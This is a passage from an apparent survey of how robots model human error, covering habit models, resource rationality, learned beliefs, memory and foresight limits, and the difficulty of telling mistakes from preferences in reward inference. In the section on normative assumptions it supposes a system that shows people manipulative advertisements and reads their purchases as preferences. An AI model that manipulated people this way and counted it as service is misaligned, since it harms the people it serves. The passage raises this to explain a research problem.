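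The pauses also made a poor model look good. As a control, the researchers trained a sequence model on random policies, with no information about the reward. It nearly matched behaviour cloning on the full recordings, largely because it kept predicting "stay", but it did poorly when the researchers removed the pauses. The Boltzmann policy distribution therefore depends heavily on the reward to predict well, and inferring a policy from a few minutes of behaviour is not enough by itself.

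The near-tie with behaviour cloning is less impressive than it sounds, because the new model predicted from everything the player had done so far in the game, while the cloned policy used only the present situation. A cloned policy with memory could have learned a player's habits too. Unlike the cloned policy, though, the new model did not need recordings from each kitchen.

### Simulated partners and fixed habits

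Laidlaw and Dragan also tested whether the model makes a robot a better teammate. Robot players trained with policies from the new distribution scored higher in all three kitchens than those trained with noisily rational policies. However, the researchers tested the robots only with a simulated human, a policy cloned from recordings they had held back. Carroll and colleagues had found that scores with this kind of simulated human correlated well with scores alongside real people.

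If people are consistent, a robot that remembers what its partner has done should have an advantage, but in the test, memory made little difference. The researchers suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. Another reason could be that the simulated partner chose each action based only on the present situation. If half of the recorded players went left around a counter and half went right, a policy cloned from all of them would pick a side at random each time, so the robot would have no personal habit to remember.

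The model also assumes that a person's policy stays fixed. In the commuter example, someone who switches to route B for good after four days on A would have to take B for four days before the robot rated B the more likely habit. After 100 days on A, it would take 100 days on B. The longer the robot has observed someone, the longer it takes to detect a change, and people who work with a robot do change. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still makes this assumption, since each of its simulated partners keeps one policy for the whole episode.

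A repeated "error" may also be a preference. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe an Overcooked kitchen with orders for both onion soup and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. A player who fetches only tomatoes scores worse, but perhaps they dislike onions. Yu and colleagues model such players as maximising a hidden reward, and they prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward fits it. But a reward of zero everywhere already fits every policy, because it makes them all equally good. The idea becomes informative only when they limit the hidden reward to a weighted sum of game events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. A robot still can't tell from the player's next move whether they are making an error or acting on a preference, because both explanations predict another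 trip for tomatoes.

### Routines as programs

Later work has tested the idea of inferring a whole pattern of behaviour with other kinds of model. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents a routine as a short computer program, such as "wait for the green light, then go". Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many candidate programs that could explain a person's actions so far, then weighs them by Bayes' rule. The action that a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With three actions and an ε of 0.1, this gives the 90% and 5% of the commuter example. ROTE's prior is different because it favours short programs and ignores reward, so a pointless routine starts out as plausible as a useful one of the same length.

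Programs can also keep track of the past, whereas the policies in the Boltzmann policy distribution depend only on the present situation. Suppose a commuter alternates between routes A and B. After A, B, A, B, the habit model above gives A a probability of only 0.33 on the fifth day, when the commuter will take A. A program that picks the route not taken the day before would be right every time. A modeller could get the same result by including yesterday's route in the description of the situation, but would have to think of doing so beforehand.

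Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten people who moved around a grid world with coloured blocks. From 20 steps of a person's behaviour, ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than behaviour cloning or a method that infers goals and beliefs. It matched the accuracy of 25 other people who made the same predictions. ROTE did better than these people on repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

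However, the participants were acting out ten scripts that the researchers had given them. The experiment therefore shows that ROTE can recognise a routine when there is one, but not how much of people's ordinary behaviour is routine. Even with assigned scripts, ROTE predicted people better when the language model could write freer code around a program's internal states than when the program had a rigid list of them.

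### Mixing habit and choice

People may follow a habit at some moments and deliberate at others. In an appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (August 2026) sketch a model of this for a robot whose aim is to preserve people's power to reach their goals. With probability ν the person acts on a default policy, which reflects habits and social norms, and otherwise they choose by noisy rationality:

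P(action) = ν × P(action under the default policy) + (1 − ν) × P(action under noisy rationality)

If the commuter's default is always route A, ν is 0.8, and noisy rationality gives A a probability of 0.31, then the mixture predicts A with probability 0.86. The mixture can make an inferior option the most likely one no matter how much reward the person loses by choosing it. Noisy rationality cannot do this, and the Boltzmann policy distribution can do it only after enough evidence.

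But if ν and the default are fixed, the mixture is a single policy, so past actions again cancel out. It predicts 0.86 on both day one and day five. To learn the habit by watching, the robot would need a prior over possible defaults and to update it, as the Boltzmann policy distribution does with policies. If ν is 1 and the default is free to vary, the mixture can also fit any behaviour, so its predictions depend on where the default comes from. Heitzig and Potham offer the mixture as an example and do not fit it to human data.

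*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a related combination on people building houses in the video game Minecraft. The default came from behaviour cloning, and a planner searched for rewarding actions while favouring those with high probability under the cloned policy. The paper compared this combination with cloning alone and with a reinforcement-learning approximation of noisy rationality. The table gives each model's cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house the model finished by itself.

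| Model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality (approximate) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Cloning with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score about 9.9, assuming natural logarithms. Noisy rationality did worse because it gave high probability to actions that people did not take. Cloning alone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a game. With the planner added, it built at close to the pace of real players and predicted actions almost as well as before.

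The default in this experiment came from 18 games by five people, so it reflects the group's tendencies more than any one player's habits. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned policy with memory predicted people better than one without. They point out that memory can capture patterns in one person's play as well as differences in skill between people. The comparison did not include the Boltzmann policy distribution, so it is unknown whether that would predict people better than a cloned policy with memory.

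## Sensible choices from wrong beliefs and limited thinking

A habit model predicts that a commuter will take the slow route again, but it doesn't explain why. If the commuter wrongly believes the slow route is shorter, taking it is a sensible choice. A robot that knows about this belief can also predict which way the commuter will go from a new starting point, and that a map would change their mind.

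Many apparent errors may be good choices given what the person believes, remembers or has time to work out. A driver who misses a motorway exit may have expected the car to slow down sooner than it did, which means their internal dynamics model (their belief about how their own actions change the world) was wrong. They may also have forgotten the exit number, or thought only a few seconds ahead and changed lanes too late. Stronger braking would help a driver who misjudged the car, but one who forgot the exit needs a reminder, and one who didn't look ahead needs an early prompt to change lanes.

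In the 2019 talk, Dragan made a similar list by asking when robots fail to act rationally. Her answers were when they have the wrong dynamics model, are still learning, can't plan far enough ahead or are averse to risk. She listed the same reasons for people and added optimism. In all these cases, a modeller can keep the exponential formula and change only how they calculate the value of each action, so that it reflects the person's beliefs, memories or planning horizon.

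### The cost of thinking

The cognitive-science basis for these models is resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe as the optimal use of limited computational resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives a formula that scores each way of making a decision:

resource rationality = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

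The person should use the highest-scoring method that their brain can carry out. Say a commuter has ten possible routes. Comparing all ten would save 4 minutes of travel on average but take 6 minutes of thought, a net loss of 2 minutes. Comparing only the two most familiar would save 3 minutes and take 1 minute of thought, a net gain of 2. The commuter should therefore compare only those two. If the best route is unfamiliar, they will miss it every time, so an efficient way of thinking can produce a systematic error.

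*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses this idea to explain why people look irrational to psychologists but impress computer scientists with the range of problems they can solve. Limited resources force people to take shortcuts that cause errors, and also to become good at using those resources.

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain how to turn the idea into predictions. They treat each piece of thinking as a mental action that carries a penalty. Deciding which mental action to do next, and when to stop thinking and act, is another Markov decision process, so a modeller can solve it with the usual tools. They cite an experiment in which people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People looked longer at the snacks they liked more. In the model, this happens because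 each moment of looking gives a noisy reading of a snack's value, and readings of the strongest candidates are the most useful for the choice.

Another of their examples may explain why people overweight rare outcomes, as they do in prospect theory. A person who judges a gamble by imagining a few of its outcomes will usually leave out the rare ones. If a prize has a 5% chance, four randomly imagined outcomes will not include it 81% of the time. Focusing on extreme outcomes makes such estimates less variable but also biases them.

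Computational rationality is a closely related term, common in research on how people use computers. It means treating people as maximising expected utility within the limits of their minds and surroundings. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) lists models of this kind for eye movements, pointing, typing and driving. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) says that recent proposals for AI alignment have adopted resource rationality because the people an AI system should serve have limited cognitive abilities and may not even have rational preferences.

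### A pilot who misjudges a thruster

Suppose a thruster changes a craft's speed by 2 for each unit of command, but the pilot believes it changes the speed by only 1. To change the speed by 4, the pilot gives a command of 4 and gets a change of 8. A robot that assumes the pilot understands the thruster would conclude that the pilot wanted 8 or was careless. A robot that knows what the pilot believes can work out that they wanted 4 and send the thruster a command of 2. It therefore halves every command, whatever the pilot is trying to do.

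Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to learn such beliefs from behaviour. The robot can't learn them as it would learn ordinary physics, because the recordings contain the person's commands and the real results, but not the results the person expected. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person chooses by noisy rationality and values each action by its believed effects:

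value of an action = the average of (reward + γ × value of the next situation), over the situations the person expects to follow

Here γ discounts later rewards. If a person believes that a weak push will do nothing, the equation gives the push a low value even when it would work.

In the example, the robot can compare two possible beliefs. Suppose it knows that the pilot wants a change of 4 and loses one point for each unit of error, and that β is 1. The available commands are the whole numbers from 0 to 4. A pilot who thinks the thruster is half as strong as it is would choose 4 with probability 0.64, while one who knows its real strength would choose it with probability 0.014. A single command of 4 therefore favours the wrong belief by about 45 to 1.

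This calculation works only because the robot knows what the pilot wants. A pilot who knew the thruster's strength and wanted a change of 8 would also choose 4, with probability 0.86. Reddy and colleagues therefore learn the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They say their algorithm could in principle learn beliefs and rewards together, but in practice this usually makes the beliefs too hard to identify. Formal proofs show more generally that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants.

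Real tasks have too many situations and possible beliefs for a direct comparison. Reddy and colleagues instead adjust the believed effects and the action values together, to minimise

−log(probability of the recorded actions) + (ρ ÷ 2) × (the squared violations of the value equation)

The first term favours values that make the person's actions likely, and the second favours beliefs consistent with those values. ρ sets how strictly the equation must hold. For continuous tasks, the algorithm checks the equation only at sampled situations.

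Even when the rewards are known, watching a person do one task is not enough to work out what they believe the buttons do. If they always steer towards the same target, a belief that every button leads straight to it would explain anything they press. That belief no longer explains their choices once they steer towards several different targets. The designer can also rule out beliefs in which a button has an effect that no real action could produce, which suits people who have mixed up the buttons.

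Once the robot has learned the beliefs, it no longer needs to know the task. It works out what result the person expects from their command, then takes the action whose real result is closest. The method assumes the robot knows the real dynamics and the person's beliefs stay fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider fixed beliefs reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive.

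### Simulated users and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose beliefs they knew. One moved around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that, for example, the left button moved them down. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the algorithm saw more tasks, and the problem was easier when the scrambling was the same everywhere on the grid. Another simulated user ignored inertia when steering an object, and so kept overshooting the target or oscillating around it. Psychologists have found that real people also underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. The algorithm recovered this user's beliefs, but it had 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks to learn from.

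In the grid, the robot failed to learn what the scrambled user wanted when it assumed that the user knew the controls, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs. An existing method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

In the test with real people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a different task. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

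Without assistance, players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions made more sense for a slower game with weaker forces. When the assistant converted their commands accordingly, players landed successfully more often (F = 109.6) and crashed less often (F = 126.3, p < 0.0001 for both). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and players increased their actions from 18 to 84 a minute, which helped them stabilise the flight.

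Participants also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All four differences except the first are significant. Players without assistance mildly agreed that the game carried out their actions but did not agree that it carried out what they intended, as one would expect of people with a wrong idea of the controls.

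The improvement in landing is weaker evidence about beliefs, because a slower lander is easier for anyone to fly. A player who knew the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also crash less often, and the study did not compare the assistant with one that only slowed the game down. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistant could help in all these cases, but a robot designed to teach the player would have to identify which one applied.

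The researchers assisted each new participant using a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. When they later fitted a model to that participant's own play, it was the same. This suggests that people share the misjudgement, so a robot can help a newcomer immediately. The study doesn't show whether the method can distinguish between people with different beliefs.

This kind of assistant also makes the wrong belief come true. The pilot in the example now gives a command of 4 and gets a change of 4, so nothing prompts them to learn the thruster's real strength. If they learned it by flying without help, they would give a command of 2, the assistant would halve it to 1, and the speed would change by only 2. The robot would then have to track how the pilot's beliefs change.

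### A partner who forgets

Beliefs about a control may stay the same for a whole session, but beliefs that depend on memory can change from one moment to the next. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who checks several unlikely places for a misplaced phone because they don't remember where they last used it. Each place is a reasonable guess given what they remember.

In this model, the person can see only part of the situation and keeps a mental list of what they have observed and done. At every step, items on the list may fade or change. The person then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief from the altered list and chooses an action by noisy rationality. If an old memory changes, everything the person concluded from it changes too, so the model has to recalculate the belief from the whole list each time.

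One test of this used a simulated T-shaped maze. An agent starts in the corridor and can look into a room at the bottom, where it sees an object such as a ball. It then has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. It earns more for getting there quickly and nothing for choosing the wrong arm. At each step, the agent loses each memory of the object with probability θ, so θ = 0 means perfect memory and θ = 1 means immediate forgetting.

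The researchers trained a separate agent for each value of θ, so each one learned the best behaviour for its own memory:

- At 0, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm.
- At 0.4, it stayed to look at the object several times.
- At 0.7, it sometimes forgot the object on the way and went back to check.
- At 1, it skipped the room and guessed.

If the agent has a 0.4 chance of forgetting a sighting in each round, looking repeatedly is sensible because a single sighting survives three rounds with probability 0.6³, or 0.22. Looking on three consecutive steps raises the probability that at least one sighting survives three rounds after the last look to 0.37. An observer who assumed the agent had perfect memory would think the repeated looks were wasted.

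To help such an agent, a robot has to infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. The number of possible memory lists grows too fast to consider them all, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter to sample them. It holds a set of guesses for θ and, for each guess, a set of simulated memories. After each move, the filter lets every simulated memory fade at its own rate, works out the resulting belief and calculates how likely the agent's actual move would be under that belief. It then gives more weight to the guesses that make the move likely.

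The estimate of θ was within 0.01 of the true value on average after 100 steps, and its error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter's estimate shifted between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because different rates of forgetting can lead to the same moves.

The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the agent of what it had seen, or tell it what to do. Reminders carried a small penalty and instructions a larger one. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or below. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave more reminders and instructions, often just before the agent had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on instructions because the agent would probably forget a reminder at once.

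All of these agents were simulated. They forgot exactly as the filter assumed, and their true θ was always one of the filter's eleven candidate values. The experiments therefore show that the inference works if the model of memory is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simple decay is probably too crude for realistic agents. People may, for example, misremember one object as another, and a robot that assumed simple fading could mistake a confident false memory for a preference.

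### Looking only a few steps ahead

Even a person with accurate beliefs and a perfect memory may not think far enough ahead. Suppose a pedestrian who steps into the road gains 1 point now but loses 5 points in a collision four time steps later. A pedestrian who plans two time steps ahead will go, while one who plans five ahead will wait. A robot that assumes people have unlimited foresight might conclude that the first pedestrian doesn't mind being hit.

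Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model in which the depth of planning varies with the situation. They cite findings that time pressure makes people plan less far ahead and that people can stop exploring a line of thought when it begins with a large loss. Their method, SC-AIRL, contains several planners that share one reward but differ in depth. Each planner adds up rewards over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. A network called the router then gives the probability of each depth in the present situation:

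P(action) = the sum over depths of P(depth in this situation) × P(action under the planner with that depth)

A short-sighted planner might cross with probability 0.9 and a far-sighted one with probability 0.2. If the router weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the pedestrian crosses with probability 0.69.

Kim and colleagues infer the reward by training a network to distinguish people's recorded moves from the planners' moves. The network's output serves as the planners' reward, so they learn to behave more like people. All depths have equal weight during this stage. The researchers then freeze the planners and fit the router to the recordings.

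They used two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people tried to cross a road within 30 seconds without being hit, and the planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people from an earlier study drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car, and the planners looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. Both tasks had five possible actions. The researchers tested the models on road layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of the training data. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's, and the model's cross-entropy (lower is better).

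| Model | Crossing: correct | Crossing: cross-entropy | Driving: correct | Driving: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies by situation (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |
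| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

SC-AIRL predicted people better than the other models that infer a reward. On the crossing task, most of the gain came from replacing unlimited foresight with a single limited depth. On the driving task, letting the depth vary within an episode contributed the most. Some of that gain may come from the router's flexibility, since it can mix four policies in whatever way best fits the recordings, whether or not the mix corresponds to how far people look ahead.

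SC-AIRL's cross-entropies are less impressive. On both tasks they were only slightly better than 1.61, the score (assuming natural logarithms) of a model that gives all five actions equal probability. SC-AIRL often ranked the right action first, but when it was wrong, it gave too little probability to the action people took. Behaviour cloning did much better on both measures, and so did a simple time-to-collision rule on the driving task. However, when the models performed the tasks themselves, SC-AIRL's success rates were slightly closer to people's than cloning's were.

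Accounting for limited foresight also made little difference to people's inferred preferences. The rewards from SC-AIRL and the standard method had correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, nearly as high as those between repeated runs of SC-AIRL. The better planning model is still useful for a robot that needs to predict a pedestrian's next step, but these results give less reason to use it for learning the pedestrian's preferences.

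### Can a limit explain any behaviour?

A modeller can make almost any behaviour look sensible by inventing a belief or limitation to explain it. The commuter on the slow route might think it is shorter, might have forgotten a faster one or might find comparing routes too much effort. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) lists memory, thinking time and physical effort among the resources that researchers have suggested are limited. A modeller who can choose the resource after seeing the behaviour, and set its weight freely, will nearly always find a model that fits. That fit is weak evidence about the person, and the robot can't rely on the model in a new situation.

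Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defends the practice of starting with an optimal model. Researchers compare the model with people's behaviour, use the differences to identify a limit such as memory, and derive a new optimal model that includes the limit. This is a reasonable way to find candidate limits, but explaining the differences that suggested a limit does not test it. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds the approach convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. A robot needs only the method, because it has to predict its partner, not judge whether they are rational.

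The best reply to the objection is that a real limit, once measured in one task, should predict behaviour in another without further adjustment. For instance, there are at least two explanations for why the pilot gives a command of 4 when they want a change of 4. The pilot may believe that the thruster is half as strong as it is, or may know its strength but have a heavy hand that always adds 2 to the command. Both explanations fit the first task perfectly. If the pilot next wants a change of 6, a pilot with the wrong belief would give a command of 6, while a heavy-handed pilot would give a command of 5. The difference also matters for the assistant, because halving the heavy-handed pilot's command would produce a change of 5 instead of 6.

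Researchers can also test an explanation for an error by changing its supposed cause. Showing the thruster's true strength on a gauge should help someone who misjudged it, but not someone who has trouble controlling how hard they press. A reminder should help someone who forgot, but not someone who never looked ahead. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their measure of foresight by putting people under time pressure.

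So far, the robotics models have passed only parts of this test. Reddy and colleagues' assistant helped new players using beliefs learned from earlier ones, so the beliefs carried over between people, but the game and the landing sites stayed the same. Kim and colleagues predicted behaviour on new road layouts. However, they fitted the depths for crossing and driving separately, using data from separate studies, so they could not check whether a person who looks far ahead on foot also does so when driving.

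Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. On the driving task, people with higher scores for impulsive action showed a larger increase in depth near the car ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task score, p = 0.003). On the crossing task, the correlation was negative and not significant (−0.25, p = 0.08). They suggest that impulsive people shift in the same direction as everyone else, but by a larger amount. If so, the measure reflects how strongly a person reacts to danger, not a fixed limit on foresight that a robot could assume across tasks. For driving, the measured shift in depth also varied considerably between training runs.

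If a robot has enough data about its task, it may not need a cognitive explanation. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. Entrants had training data on 90 pairs of gambles, and models from psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, but a model that combined several of the classic theories did equally well with far less data.

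## What a wrong error model costs, and telling mistakes from preferences

With enough recordings of people's behavior, a robot can predict what they will do without a theory of why they err. Working out what they want is harder, because the recordings contain only what people did. For that, the robot also needs an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs turn into actions, including mistakes. If the error model is wrong, the robot can take a mistake for a preference.

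Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example in *Human irrationality* of a small grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans at most four moves ahead never considers the top reward and walks to the bottom one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality would expect this choice only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, so it infers this even if the top reward is far larger.

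To measure the cost of such errors, Chan and colleagues simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew. They started from the calculation a rational person would use to value an action and changed one part at a time:

| Part of the calculation | Bias that results from changing it |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random errors, as in noisy rationality |
| The chance of each outcome | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
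| The reward of each outcome | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards over time | Attention to the most intense moment only |
| The weight on later rewards | Short-sightedness |

The simulated people moved around 20 random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. The robot watched up to 30 actions, updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule and received a score of −log(the probability it gave to the true reward), so lower was better. A robot that learned nothing would score 4.16 if all 64 rewards started out equally likely. With biased people, a robot that assumed noisy rationality did far worse than one with the correct model of their bias. In some cases, the first robot would have done better ignoring their behaviour, because its model made it confident in the wrong reward. However, Chan and colleagues set β to 10 in advance, so the comparison does not show how well a fitted β would have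 done.

The error model did not have to be exact. When the robot knew the type of bias but not its strength, it often did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. It even did better when it confused two types of short-sightedness, namely ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps and discounting later rewards too steeply.

### Three explanations for one commuter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot cannot learn a person's biases and wants together just by watching them, however long it watches.

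Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The robot can observe only the resulting policy. To make the robot's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching.

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

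Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Take a commuter who always walks to work by route A. Three very simple explanations fit:

| How the commuter chooses | Reward for route A | Reward for other routes | How a robot could help |
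|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Keep route A clear |
| Always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Steer the commuter away from A |
| Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |

All three explanations in the table predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they differ on what would help the commuter. They are also close to the simplest explanations possible. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so a program that describes both can't be much shorter than one that describes the policy alone. Each explanation adds only a short instruction to a description of the policy, such as "give 1 point for whatever the commuter does".

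The same reversal works on more sensible explanations. Suppose the commuter likes short walks but tends to overestimate the length of unfamiliar routes. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a commuter who hates short walks and is bad at avoiding them. The behaviour is identical, and the program differs only slightly in length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for products, so a full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each type of product. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a reasonable explanation contains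 information that the behaviour does not.

Their proofs show only that the programs have comparable lengths, and even a small difference in length can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. If the reversed explanation needed ten more bits than the true one, the odds against it would be about 1,000 to 1. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and the reversed explanation could be the shorter one in another language. Simplicity could select the right explanation in some languages, but a designer would need a reason other than simplicity to choose one of them.

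More familiar ambiguities in reward inference are easier to resolve. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve them if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But this assumes that the demonstrator follows a standard model of choice with a known level of noise. New environments don't help to choose between the three explanations of the commuter's behavior, since all three fit whatever the commuter does there.

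### Assumptions that get around the problem

To tell mistakes from preferences, the robot needs information beyond the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They point out that people must share such assumptions, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

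Noisy rationality with a positive β is one such assumption. In a single choice, reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the robot can't conclude that people tend to choose what they like unless its designer rules out negative values of β. A weaker assumption is that people are close to noisily rational. The robot can then start with that model and adjust it to fit their biases. It could instead observe people in tasks where the reward is known and assume that they make the same kinds of errors elsewhere.

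A robot could also use evidence about how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do the same for a person, we would have to know what the processes in her brain represent.

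The problem is worse when the robot can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases are consistent with a rational person who wants the product, but also with someone the advertisements have led to act against unchanged preferences. Without an assumption about which influences are legitimate, the system could count successful manipulation as good service.

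### When noisy rationality is wrong but good enough

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong an error model can be before a robot with unlimited data infers the wrong reward. The robot looks for a reward that would produce the behaviour it has seen if its error model were correct. Skalse and Abate compare this reward with the true one by two standards. The looser standard requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

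Noisy rationality meets the looser standard if and only if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent. The person must also take every action at least occasionally, although Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms could work without this condition.

This condition allows many kinds of error. For instance, a driver can be precise on familiar streets and erratic at roundabouts, as long as the right exit is still the one they take most often. But the tower-building experiment violates the condition if the reward is the number of points, since most people built the tower worth less on average. The commuter who habitually takes a slower route and the pilot who misjudges the thruster also violate it.

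By the stricter standard, noisy rationality works only if the person really is noisily rational, though the robot may have the wrong β. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person who takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 1 works backwards from these frequencies:

| Route | True reward | Frequency | Inferred reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 0 |
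| B | 1 | 10% | −1.61 |
| C | 0 | 40% | −0.22 |

The robot correctly concludes that route A is best. If roadworks close route A, though, it will recommend C, which is the worst.

Other standard models tolerate less misspecification. A model that assumes people always choose optimally fails under any misspecification. A third model assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable. By the stricter standard, this model tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus, a result that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats.

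Nearly every model fails if the robot is wrong about how actions change the world or how much the person discounts later rewards. Suppose someone can have 1 point now or 1.5 points three steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8. The later reward is then worth 0.77 to them, so they usually take the point now. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.9 would expect them to wait, because 1.5 × 0.9³ is 1.09. When they don't, it infers that the later reward is smaller than it is. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount surprising, because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

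These theorems require an exact match, so a robot that gets one rare situation slightly wrong fails, just as a very inaccurate one does. Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discounts and dynamics would give similar policies, but they left this for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they studied the size of the errors and found that a very mild misspecification can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. So a designer can't assume that a model that predicts behaviour almost perfectly will infer the reward almost perfectly.

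### Careless, or not very interested

The wrong β is harmless in the stricter theorem because choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so a robot with unlimited data can compensate by rescaling the reward. Someone who takes the better of two routes 88% of the time may be a careful chooser (β = 1) who values it 2 points more than the other route, or a careless one (β = 0.1) who values it 20 points more.

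Chan and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated person whose β was fixed at 100. The person acted closer to optimally when two rewards were worth 4 each than when they were worth 1 each.

If the robot only needs to know which route the person prefers, the scale makes no difference. But suppose the robot could guide the person to the better route every time, and doing so took 1 point off each trip. The person's mistakes lose 0.24 points per trip on average if the gap is 2, and 2.4 points if it is 20. The robot should help only if the gap is 20, but it can't tell from the person's choices whether the gap is 2 or 20. The same problem arises when it has to weigh one person's wants against another's.

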